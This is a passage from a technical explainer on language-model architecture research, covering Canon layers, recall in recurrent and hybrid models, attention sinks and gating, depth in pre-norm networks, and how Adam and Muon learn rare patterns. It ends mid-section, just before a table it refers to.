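Mamba doesn't always need its convolution. In a second task, associative treecall, a grammar generates the sequences, and the distance between a key and its value varies, as it does in ordinary sentences. Mamba was the best architecture on this task. Without its convolution it still gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, and it had learned two-layer induction instead. A short convolution isn't enough for recall either, since Hyena has one and does poorly. These were tiny models trained on a single task, so the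 mechanisms may differ in a large language model.

### Canon layers

If connecting neighbouring tokens is so useful, one could give every architecture a cheap way to do it. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, proposed Canon layers, named after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody with a delay. A Canon layer replaces the vector h(t) at each position with

w₀ ⊙ h(t) + w₁ ⊙ h(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ h(t−2) + w₃ ⊙ h(t−3)

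where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and training sets the weights. The recommended version also adds the original h(t) to the result. The smeared key described earlier mixes two neighbouring keys in a similar way, but Canon layers can go in four places in each block: before attention, inside it, before the feed-forward part and inside that.

In a copying test, a one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 dimensions to copy 500 tokens. With two layers, or with one layer and Canon, 16 dimensions were enough for perfect copying. With Canon, attention doesn't need to use a layer to move information to the next token.

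### Synthetic tasks for comparing architectures

To compare architectures one skill at a time, Allen-Zhu trained models of GPT-2 size and smaller from scratch on artificial data, with a separate task for each skill:

- Depo lists links between items in random order and asks which item is k links away from a given one.
- Brevo asks for everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a network of dependencies.
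- Capo measures how many bits of invented biographies a model stores per parameter.
- Mano requires several steps of arithmetic modulo 23, using results that the model has memorised.
- Lano requires sequences that obey the rules of an artificial grammar.

In Depo and Mano, the model must answer without writing out intermediate steps. All architectures get the same number of training steps, so the tasks measure how quickly each one learns a skill when examples are plentiful.

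Canon made the largest difference on Depo. In one version, transformers trained on questions of up to eight links had near-zero accuracy at four links, but with Canon they exceeded 50% at eight. The gain in knowledge storage was much smaller, at 10% to 15%. With Canon, gated linear attention, which adds a forget gate to linear attention, went from following one link to four. Mamba2, a later version of Mamba, dropped to the level of gated linear attention when Allen-Zhu removed its built-in convolution. Some of the apparent advantage of the more elaborate recurrent layers therefore came from a simple convolution that the others lacked.

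Saving one attention layer can't explain such a large gain in depth. Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small fraction of the gain, and in some runs Canon did not speed up the learning of single-link questions. Allen-Zhu argues that a model learns short chains first and has to readjust its early layers for longer ones, and that Canon speeds up these adjustments by giving the gradient a direct route back to earlier tokens. The ablations fit this explanation, but they don't trace the gradient's route, so they don't rule out others.

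### Results after a trillion tokens

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, then tested these findings on web text in 64 training runs with models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models of all three sizes were trained on one trillion tokens, and some 1.3-billion-parameter transformers on two trillion.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving, the 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 60.6% without Canon and 62.4% with it. The Canon version reached the plain model's final score with about 28% fewer tokens. The reduction was about 32% at 3 billion parameters and 25% at 1.3 billion, so the benefit showed no sign of disappearing as models grew. In every setting, the worst Canon run beat the best plain run in average score across 13 benchmarks.

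The 28% saving is uncertain because Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate but did not repeat runs with different random seeds. It also combines the effects of Canon and a change to position encoding, which the Canon transformers applied to only a quarter of the usual dimensions. Canon adds less than 0.2% to the parameters, but a simple implementation made each step about 13% slower, which reduces the saving in training time to about 20%. More efficient code cut the slowdown to about 2% to 3%.

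The recurrent models in the study all kept their built-in convolutions, and Canon added mixing in three more places. Gated DeltaNet beat gated linear attention at every size without Canon, but with it their benchmark averages were within 0.3 points of each other and their loss curves nearly coincided. Allen-Zhu concludes that the delta rule may mostly help with mixing nearby tokens, although Gated DeltaNet kept a one-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. The similar averages are only weak evidence that the rule has no other benefit, because the benchmarks rarely require a model to find one pair among many, which is where the rule should help most, based on the small example above.

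### Retrieval from short contexts

With Canon layers, both gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet had higher benchmark averages than the best transformer at every size, but they did much worse on a simple retrieval test. In the test, the model reads the birth years of five invented people, with unrelated Wikipedia passages in between, and has to give the year for one of them.

Without the unrelated passages, all models scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%, while the 8-billion-parameter recurrent models scored 94.9% to 98.2% and the worst 1.3-billion-parameter recurrent model scored 72.5%. The largest recurrent models did much worse with 2,000 tokens. The best of them scored 68.2%, while both transformers of that size scored more than 97%.

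A simple shortage of memory does not explain this. Each recurrent layer in the 8-billion-parameter models has a state of about a million numbers. An attention layer in the transformer of that size stores 2,048 numbers per token, so it takes about 500 tokens to store as much. The text was also no longer than what the models had seen in training, since the smaller recurrent models had trained on contexts of more than 12,000 tokens.

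A popular retrieval test doesn't detect the problem. It hides a sentence about a "special magic number" in unrelated text, and all the models found it at least 99.4% of the time with 500 tokens of background. The sentence is so out of place that even a recurrent model has a strong cue to keep it, whereas a birth year looks like ordinary text.

### Capacity and what training develops

Recurrent models might fail to recall earlier text because their state can't hold enough, or because ordinary training doesn't teach them to use it. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) separated these two explanations in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* by training the same kinds of layer directly on recall.

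When a sequence contained many random key-value pairs, plain linear attention and DeltaNet could retrieve about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. Changing the number of parameters without changing the state size made little difference. Retrieval can succeed even with more keys than dimensions because the right value only has to score higher than the others. From these results, Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that one layer with the state size of their language models could retrieve about 3,600 pairs. In a test with 4,096 pairs, DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 and plain linear attention 3,018.

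Ordinary pre-training did not produce anything close to this. The researchers trained models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text, then gave them a passage followed by its repetition. At each position they supplied the correct preceding tokens and checked whether the model predicted the next one. With passages of 2,048 tokens, softmax attention predicted 95.4% of the repeated tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy fell to around 50%, about what it achieved without seeing the passage first.

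After further training on copying, the same DeltaNet model reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens. Its state had been large enough before, but the model had not learned to use it in this way during pre-training. The further training also lowered its accuracy on text with nothing to copy, from 49.4% to 22.4%.

Part of the reason is that better recall barely lowers the average loss on ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of tokens in web text complete a rare token pair already seen in the same context. On these tokens, the recurrent models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 higher than that of softmax attention, which adds just 0.002 to 0.004 to their average loss. One recurrent model, Kimi Delta Attention, even had a slightly lower average loss than softmax attention despite being worse at recall.

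Scarce rewards can't be the whole explanation, because softmax attention learned to copy from the same training text. Copying must also be harder for recurrent layers to learn. Forget gates may add to the difficulty. On the synthetic recall task, gated models learned more slowly than ungated ones. In a separate copying test with 4,096 random tokens, plain linear attention scored 91.4% and Kimi Delta Attention 48.5%, although their states were the same size. Many of Kimi Delta Attention's gates kept erasing information needed later.

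Lindqvist and Orvieto also tried to improve recall without sacrificing so much else. During the last fifth of pre-training, they repeated some sentences later in the same context. They also gave extra weight in the loss to tokens that the full context made much more likely than a short context did. The weight was the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at five, so a token that became four times as likely counted four times. Tokens with a ratio below about 2.7 kept their normal weight.

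Together, the two changes raised the recurrent models' average accuracy by 18.5 percentage points at extracting facts from documents and by 5.2 at answering questions about a text. They also closed the gap in loss on distant rare pairs, but only relative to softmax attention with ordinary training, because softmax attention also improved with the same changes. General language modelling became slightly worse. The experiments were small, and it is unclear how much of the gain would remain after training on a trillion tokens.

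### What small experiments can predict

Many academic comparisons train models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text. At that scale, Allen-Zhu found that most differences between carefully tuned architectures disappeared on standard benchmarks, although recurrent models still did worse on tasks that rely heavily on retrieval. Typical gains were about 2%, while changing the random starting weights or the order of the data could shift accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Tuning also removes differences caused only by one model's poorly chosen learning rate.

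Models trained at that scale lack some skills altogether. A typical two-step question gives the birth years of three people, matches each of them with another person born in the same year, and asks when one of those other people was born. No model did better than guessing, so the results could not show which architectures were better. The later trillion-token runs did show Canon's benefit, but they also used better data, and Allen-Zhu can't tell whether the longer training or the better data mattered more.

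Two-step questions remained difficult in those runs. Guessing among the three years would give 33.3% accuracy, and only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of unrelated text. The larger runs therefore can't confirm the large gains in multi-step retrieval that Canon showed on Depo.

The synthetic tasks did also predict that Canon would help transformers, that it would help gated linear attention more than it would help Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, and that recurrent models would lag at retrieval. These predictions came from models with under 100 million parameters, at between a hundredth and a thousandth of the cost per run, so they are good evidence for the method. But the same researcher designed Canon and the tasks and ran the large tests, so independent replication would be valuable.

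Synthetic tasks are less useful for predicting what a model will learn from ordinary text, because they provide far more examples of the skill than the web does. Lindqvist and Orvieto's recurrent layers could retrieve thousands of pairs after training directly on the task, yet models with the same layers hardly used a repeated passage after ordinary pre-training. The choice of task also matters. Associative recall alone would have suggested that Mamba can't form pairs without its convolution, but associative treecall shows that it can. The tasks also did not predict the size of the token saving on web text.

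### Models that combine both kinds of layer

Several developers have released hybrid models that combine the two kinds of layer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H as examples. Most hybrids alternate the layers. The smallest Qwen3.5 model has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers, according to *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026). *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes Falcon-H1, which instead runs Mamba2 and attention side by side in each layer and adds their outputs. It also cites an analysis of 72 hybrids in which three to six recurrent layers per attention layer worked best.

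Some designs use even less attention. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) mentions a model with hundreds of billions of parameters that has one attention layer for every seven linear ones. It also cites a controlled comparison of 8-billion-parameter models in which a hybrid with a small share of attention layers beat both pure designs.

The usual argument for hybrids is that recurrent layers reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts, while a few attention layers preserve access to exact details. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) argues for keeping some attention because a fixed-size state has limited memory. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) also assigns precise retrieval to attention, but it says recurrent layers track changing information efficiently, a benefit beyond saving resources.

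The evidence on elicitation makes the memory argument less convincing at short lengths, where the state has spare capacity. Allen-Zhu suggests instead that recurrent layers are better at knowledge and very short contexts, and that hybrids need attention because recurrent layers learn retrieval poorly. If so, better training could reduce how much attention a hybrid needs. Allen-Zhu's main experiments don't include hybrids, so they don't test this idea directly. One could test it by varying the share of attention layers and measuring how well each model recalls a birth year after several thousand tokens.

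## How softmax, normalisation and residual connections shape attention and depth

Softmax attention retrieves well because a head can put nearly all its weight on one earlier token. But the weights always add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when nothing in the earlier text is relevant. Trained transformers usually handle this by attending to the first token, whatever it is. Normalisation and residual connections also have side effects, including extremely large internal values and late layers that contribute little.

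### Attention sinks

Suppose a head looks for apostrophes and the text so far has none. If five earlier tokens all have a score of 0, each gets 20% of the weight, and the head adds the average of five irrelevant value vectors to the current vector. If the first token has a score of 5 instead, while the other four stay at 0, its weight is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4) = 148.4 / 152.4, or 97.4%. The other four share the remaining 2.6%. If the first token's value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the current vector.

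*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a head of this kind that other researchers found in Google's Gemma 7B. The head acts on apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text.

An attention sink is a token that attracts a lot of attention but carries little information. The first token is well placed to become one because every later position can attend to it. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, that the first token receives the most attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. Sinks also form on punctuation and, in image models, on background patches.

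Small models have sinks too, but weaker ones. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026), a model with 124 million parameters put 6% of its attention on the first token, whose value vector was 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. At 350 million parameters, the figures were 11% and 0.36.

### Massive activations

The first token's internal vector often contains a few values thousands of times larger than usual, which researchers call massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add the huge values, the residual connections carry them through most of the network, and late layers cancel them by adding equally large values of the opposite sign.

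In Llama 2 7B, an early feed-forward layer multiplies two projections of its input, so its output grows with the square of the input's component along a particular direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it the same way in every text. This turns nearly any first token towards the direction that the feed-forward layer amplifies. In the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position.

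Normalisation then makes these vectors almost identical. The usual method, RMSNorm, replaces a vector h of d numbers with

√d × h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. This keeps the direction and discards the length, which also changes the effective learning rate. The vector (1000, 1, −2, 3) becomes roughly (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.006), and (1000, −3, 1, 2) becomes roughly (2, −0.006, 0.002, 0.004). The differences between the two tokens have practically disappeared. The first token therefore has nearly the same key in every text, and a head can learn queries that match it.

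This explains how massive activations help create sinks, but sinks can form without them. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and changed one part of the design at a time. The table shows some of their results. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and the sink ratio measures how common sinks are across heads.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
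|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| Gate computed from the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
| Gate computed from the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1 | 1,966 |
| Gate with fixed values | 10.1 | 42.2 | 1,922 |

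Both changes to normalisation removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks in place. Computing the loss only at later positions made sinks much rarer, while the largest activation grew tenfold. The two phenomena therefore don't seem to depend on each other, and since perplexity barely changed in either case, neither seems essential for predicting text.

The sink ratio also depends on the size of each head. It fell to 4.1% with 8 dimensions per head instead of 128, presumably because a small head has too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. But these models had a higher perplexity, 11.3.

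### Gates after attention

A more direct solution is to let a head switch its output off. A gate multiplies the output Y of attention by numbers between 0 and 1:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where X is the current token's normalised vector, W is a learned matrix and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, even though its attention weights still add up to one.

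Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants of this idea in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. Most comparisons used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. Putting the gate directly after attention worked best, lowering perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, a drop of about 0.045 in loss. This gate added 201 million parameters. Using the same number for more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A smaller gate with a single value per head, which added 1.6 million parameters, reached 5.792.

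The gate also reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activations from about 1,053 to 94. Qiu and colleagues found no attention sinks in the gated mixture-of-experts model or in a gated dense model with 1.7 billion parameters, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

The gate can replace sinks only if it responds to the current text. When the gate's values were learned but fixed, the first token still received 36.4% of the attention. The share was 45.1% when the gate could never fall below 0.5, and 29.7% when the gate acted on the values before attention combined them. The sink remained in this last variant although the largest activations fell to 125, which is further evidence that sinks don't depend on large activations.

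The experiments by Sun and colleagues support this, since only the gate computed from the current vector nearly eliminates sinks in the table above. This makes sense because whether a head is useful depends on the context, which a gate can't reflect if it is fixed or based only on the token's identity. A single gate for all heads also left a sink ratio of 31.2%, so heads need to switch off independently.

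### What gating improves

The improvement in loss varies a lot. For the dense model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity fell only from 6.180 to 6.130, or about 0.008 in loss. Qiu and colleagues had narrowed the feed-forward layers to keep the parameter count equal. In a deeper version trained on one trillion tokens with larger batches, perplexity fell from 7.363 to 7.101.

Removing sinks can't account for all of the gain in the mixture-of-experts model, because even the fixed gate lowered perplexity to 5.917. Qiu and colleagues suggest that gates help by adding a non-linear step between the value and output matrices, which otherwise combine into a single linear map. They apply this explanation to the fixed gate too, but multiplying by fixed numbers is linear, and the output matrix could have learned the same rescaling. The fixed gate may instead help by making training easier.

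Wang tried to separate the benefits of gating in models with 10 to 350 million parameters. To test abstention alone, Wang gave each head a learned number b and added e^b to the softmax denominator. With four ordinary keys of score 0 and b = 5, the ordinary tokens together receive 2.6% of the weight, as in the first example, but the remaining 97.4% is now assigned to no token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the same mechanism.

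This lowered the loss by 0.0185 in the smallest models and by 0.0052 at 124 million parameters. Adding a gate that can suppress irrelevant features in each value lowered it by another 0.0036 and 0.0054 respectively. At 350 million parameters, the gate's additional gain was 0.0089, but the gain from the first change ranged from 0.001 to 0.027 across three random seeds, too widely to show a trend. The small gains from built-in abstention suggest that an ordinary sink is a fairly good substitute for it.

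Gating also makes training more stable. The dense models had fewer sudden jumps in loss with gating, and in the one-trillion-token runs the gated model trained well at a learning rate of 0.008, while the ungated one diverged. In a shorter run, normalising each layer's output prevented a failure at the same learning rate. According to the table, this normalisation keeps sinks but reduces massive activations, so the stability probably comes from the smaller activations. Qiu and colleagues likewise suspect that very large values cause rounding errors in the low-precision arithmetic used for training.

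Gating helped most on long texts. After further training on sequences of about 32,000 tokens, models with and without gates scored almost the same on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, at 79.8% and 79.5%. Qiu and colleagues then stretched the models' position encoding to handle 128,000 tokens without more training. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8% and the ungated one 31.7%. The researchers suspect that attention sinks adapt poorly to a changed position encoding, but have no rigorous explanation.

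### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo proved that softmax attention cannot solve certain tasks without a sink. In the task he analysed, every sequence begins with a fixed start token and has one trigger token at a random later position. The model must output the average of the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. Each token's vector indicates whether it is the start token, the trigger or an ordinary token. For trigger and ordinary tokens, the vector also includes random values drawn from a continuous distribution.

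The theorem for one layer measures a model's error at the worst position in the worst possible sequence. If this error is small enough, then at every position except the trigger, the weight on the start token is almost certainly close to one. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose an ordinary token regularly gets a substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero. The value matrix must then map such tokens almost to zero. By considering shorter sequences, the proof rules out that their contributions merely cancel.
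2. The content is random, so these tokens must include two that clearly differ in content.
3. If each of the two in turn stands between the start token and the trigger, the correct averages at the trigger differ. But the value matrix has erased the difference, so the model must be badly wrong in at least one case.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. The proof covers attention-only models, without residual connections or feed-forward layers. Small experiments with residual connections also produced sinks, though not in every head.

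The start token receives attention because the weights must add up to one. Ran-Milo showed this by replacing softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't normalise the rest. A single layer with this function can solve the task perfectly without putting any weight on the start token.

Predicting text is less strict than this task, because a small unwanted output from one head rarely ruins a prediction and later layers can correct it. This may be why sinks became rare when Sun and colleagues counted the loss only at later positions. An even average over more than a thousand tokens varies little from text to text, so it might be harmless, although nobody has tested this explanation. The task requires a head to be able to produce an output near zero, which softmax attention does by using a sink. The gating results show that language models don't need sinks if they have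 another way to do this.

### Why later layers change the sum less

Most current language models are pre-norm networks, in which each attention or feed-forward part normalises its input and adds its output to the unnormalised vector:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(norm(h(ℓ−1)))

The sum of the layers' outputs usually gets longer with every layer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates its length by assuming that each output has length 1 and an independent direction. The squared lengths then add up, so the sum has length √L after L layers. The fifth layer's output is therefore half as long as the sum it joins, and the 101st layer's is a tenth as long. Real outputs are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

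A later layer could compensate by producing a longer output. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that weight decay discourages this by keeping weights small. If the layer's output grows anyway, the sum becomes even longer, which makes it harder for the layers after it to have an effect.

The original transformer avoided this growth by normalising after each addition (post-norm). However, this leaves the gradient no direct route back to the early layers, which makes deep networks hard to train. *Mix-LN* (2024) compared both designs by removing layers from trained models with 130 million parameters. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any layer after the first made hardly any difference. In the post-norm model, the last few layers were essential and the early ones mattered little.

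Researchers call the weak contribution of late layers the curse of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that increasing the number of layers from 12 to 32, with all else equal, made the layers less useful on average and more interchangeable. One proposed explanation of the scaling laws also involves many layers making small, similar refinements. The problem doesn't seem to be worse in larger models, since *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the share of layers a model uses effectively stays about the same as models grow.

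### Attempts to use depth better

One proposed correction, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ to limit the growth of the sum. Independent tests have been disappointing. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no improvement on three measures of how much models use their later layers. Models that gained layers during training did better, so the training procedure also affects how much depth a network uses. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256.

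Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, compared ten designs at a nearly fixed size of 400 million parameters. Deeper models had to be narrower, so extra layers helped only if they more than made up for the lost width. In ordinary pre-norm models, the loss rose from 2.759 with 16 layers to 2.782 with 32. With most other changes to normalisation, including LayerNorm Scaling, greater depth still did not consistently help.

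Models with either of two changes to their residual connections continued to improve up to 70 layers. Hyper-connections keep several parallel sums of layer outputs instead of one and learn how to mix them. With them, the loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699 as the number of layers doubled. Attention residuals let each layer choose a weighted mixture of all earlier layers' outputs, and the loss fell from 2.751 to 2.718.

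Wang and colleagues tested whether later layers depended on one another by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the updates of the layers after it changed. They also swapped pairs of layers and measured the change in loss. The table gives the percentage of layer pairs with a strong effect in 32-layer models, excluding the first quarter of the network.

| Design | Strong effect when skipping | Strong effect when swapping |
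|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 1 | 8 |
| Hyper-connections | 7 | 35 |
| Attention residuals | 16 | 46 |

However, when single layers were removed and the model was tested on science questions, only the first layer was very important, both with hyper-connections and in the pre-norm model. A network can therefore benefit from more layers even if losing almost any one of them does little harm, so layer removal is weak evidence that a layer is useless. Removing layers did more damage in *SiameseNorm* (2026), a design that combines pre-norm and post-norm, than in a pre-norm model, but the same caution applies to that result.

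It is unclear how well these improvements carry over to large models. Attention residuals still benefited from depth at 1.6 billion parameters, but hyper-connections no longer showed a clear trend, and one run with 500 million parameters became unstable. Versions of both designs that used fewer resources or were more stable had low losses but did not consistently gain from depth. Increasing depth from 16 to 70 layers at the same model size also raised the computation needed to process a 4,096-token input by nearly half and more than doubled the memory for keys and values.

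Post-norm may still be an option for very deep networks. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) changed post-norm's residual connections to preserve the gradient and reported better results than pre-norm from 64 to 1,024 layers. Their design, KEEL, had no clear advantage from depth in DepthBench, but those experiments stopped at 70 layers.

### Needed abilities and workarounds

An attention head must be able to contribute nothing when the text contains nothing relevant to it. Heads can do this by attending to the first token. Gated models predict at least as well without this behaviour, so it is a workaround for softmax, which forces each head's attention weights to sum to one. Massive activations are mostly a by-product of pre-norm networks, where they help produce this attention to the first token but are not required for it.

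Although attention sinks are a workaround, a trained model can depend on them. Ran-Milo cites evidence that deleting the first tokens' keys and values from a trained model's memory makes its performance collapse. Better training doesn't remove sinks either. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training text to 200 billion tokens, perplexity fell from 10.1 to 9.5, but the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3%.

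Small updates in late layers may be a useful way to refine a prediction gradually, but the results with hyper-connections and attention residuals suggest that pre-norm networks waste some of their depth. This waste is a side effect of making deep networks trainable, and at least some of it is probably avoidable.

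## How the optimiser divides learning between common and rare patterns

The optimiser affects how quickly a model learns rare words and facts. In the solvable model with one weight per pattern, gradient descent takes ten times as long to learn a pattern that is ten times rarer. Adam can remove much of this delay, and Muon can remove it in some cases where Adam can't.

### From gradients to updates

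Gradient descent changes each weight by −ηg, where g is the weight's gradient and η is the learning rate. Most practical optimisers also use momentum, which combines the current gradient with earlier ones. For a weight matrix with gradient G, a common version is

B(t) = μ B(t−1) + G(t)

with μ slightly below one. If μ is 0.95, gradients that keep pointing the same way add up to 20 times a single gradient, while random differences between batches partly cancel.

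Sign descent keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η sign(g(t))

A weight with a gradient of 0.001 therefore moves as far as one with a gradient of 0.9.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m(t) = β₁ m(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g(t)

v(t) = β₂ v(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g(t)²

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η m̂(t) / (√v̂(t) + ε)

Here m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ) correct for the averages starting at zero, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. AdamW also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ sets the weight decay. If β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero, Adam's update becomes g/|g|, which is sign descent, so theorists often study sign descent instead of Adam. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) found that the two behaved very similarly in small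 classifiers.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats a weight matrix as a whole. Its update is based on the singular value decomposition, which writes the momentum matrix as a sum

B = σ₁ p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂ p₂q₂ᵀ + …

The vectors p are perpendicular to one another and have length one, and so are the vectors q. The positive numbers σ are the singular values, and each gives the strength of one term. Muon replaces every non-zero singular value by one:

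U = p₁q₁ᵀ + p₂q₂ᵀ + …

W(t+1) = W(t) − η U

Strong and weak directions of the gradient then change the weights equally.

Computing the full decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates U with Newton-Schulz iterations. It divides B by the root of the sum of its squared entries and then repeats the following step five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

The step leaves the directions unchanged and turns each singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵, usually with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315 (Shi, Wang and Li, 2026, *MeqMuon*). Repeating the step five times turns a value of 0.1 into 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. Muon's developers chose the coefficients to make small values grow as fast as possible, according to a comment in the original code, reproduced in the software package nequip. The results generally lie between 0.7 and 1.3, as lucaslingle notes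 in the blog post *AdamW or Muon?*.

Muon updates only the matrices inside the hidden layers, while AdamW updates the embeddings, the readout and parameters that aren't matrices. Versions for large models also add weight decay and rescale the update U. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the typical entry of U has size 1/√max(m, n), so without rescaling, large matrices would change very slowly. Multiplying U by 0.2 × √max(m, n) brings the typical entry to about 0.2, similar to AdamW's.

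### Rare words under gradient descent

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) traced much of Adam's advantage over gradient descent to word frequencies. They trained a small GPT-2 model and divided the vocabulary by frequency into groups that each made up about 10% of the text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare-word groups, while Adam made progress on every group.

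In the solvable model, suppose gradient descent uses a learning rate just high enough to learn the most common word in one step. The error on a word 10,000 times rarer then shrinks by only 1/10,000 of its current value per step, so halving it takes about 6,900 steps. Raising the learning rate much further would make the weight for the common word unstable. Under sign descent, every error shrinks by the same amount per step, whatever the word's frequency. With a fixed learning rate, however, the weights end up oscillating around the solution.

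If 99% of the examples belong to one class and 1% to another, learning the rare class slowly has little effect on the average loss. But text has thousands of rare words, which together make up a large part of it, so learning them slowly matters more.

Gradient descent does much better on image data sets, which usually have balanced classes, than on text. Kunstner and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the problem in images by adding rare classes to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 examples per class. They added about 10,000 classes with five examples each, made by copying existing images and putting a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which were half of the data, while Adam learned both the common and the rare classes. In a larger network trained on photographs, the two optimisers performed similarly when classes were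 balanced, but Adam did better when class frequencies followed Zipf's law. Vision transformers showed the same pattern.

The gap between Adam and gradient descent on rare classes appeared even in a linear model with random inputs unrelated to the labels, so it doesn't require attention, depth or language. It also appeared when each step used all the data, which rules out gradient noise as the main cause. Sign descent did about as well as Adam, whereas rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped rare classes much less. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped gradient descent.

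Kunstner and colleagues also proved the effect in a simple case in which every class has a single input vector, perpendicular to the others. Let z be the gap between the score of the correct class and the other scores. Once z is large, the loss on that class is roughly proportional to e^(−z). For a class with frequency π, gradient descent increases z at a rate proportional to π e^(−z), which makes the loss fall as

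1/(πt)

where t is the training time. A class ten times rarer thus takes ten times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, z grows at a constant rate, so the loss falls exponentially and the frequency makes no difference.

The proof assumes very small steps, because gradient descent could solve this problem in one enormous step. The inputs also lie along the coordinate axes, which favours sign descent. Imbalance alone does not always slow gradient descent. Kunstner and colleagues constructed imbalanced data with nearly perpendicular examples, and gradient descent learned it quickly. They don't claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

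This account can't directly explain why Muon does better than Adam. It concerns the frequency of the word to be predicted, which affects the readout most directly, and AdamW normally updates the readout even in models trained with Muon.

### Two facts in one matrix

The matrices that Muon does update may store facts as an associative memory:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Each key k represents a question, such as where the United Nations has its headquarters, and the value v represents the answer. Training stores these pairs in the weights. The state of a linear-attention layer has the same structure, but it stores pairs from the current text.

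As an illustration, suppose a two-by-two matrix has to store two facts with frequencies 0.9 and 0.1. The key and value of the common fact both point along a = (1, 1)/√2, and those of the rare fact point along b = (1, −1)/√2. With a squared-error loss and weights of zero, the gradient, up to its sign, is

0.9 aaᵀ + 0.1 bbᵀ = [[0.5, 0.4], [0.4, 0.5]]

All four entries are positive, so sign descent adds the same amount to every weight. Multiplying a matrix of ones by a gives 2a, but multiplying it by b gives zero, so only the common fact improves. The singular values of the gradient are 0.9 and 0.1. Muon replaces both with 1, which turns the gradient into the identity matrix and improves the two facts equally.

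If the two facts instead use the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the gradient has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Taking the sign of each entry gives the identity matrix, so sign descent now does as well as Muon. The table gives the progress on each fact in one step, in multiples of the learning rate.

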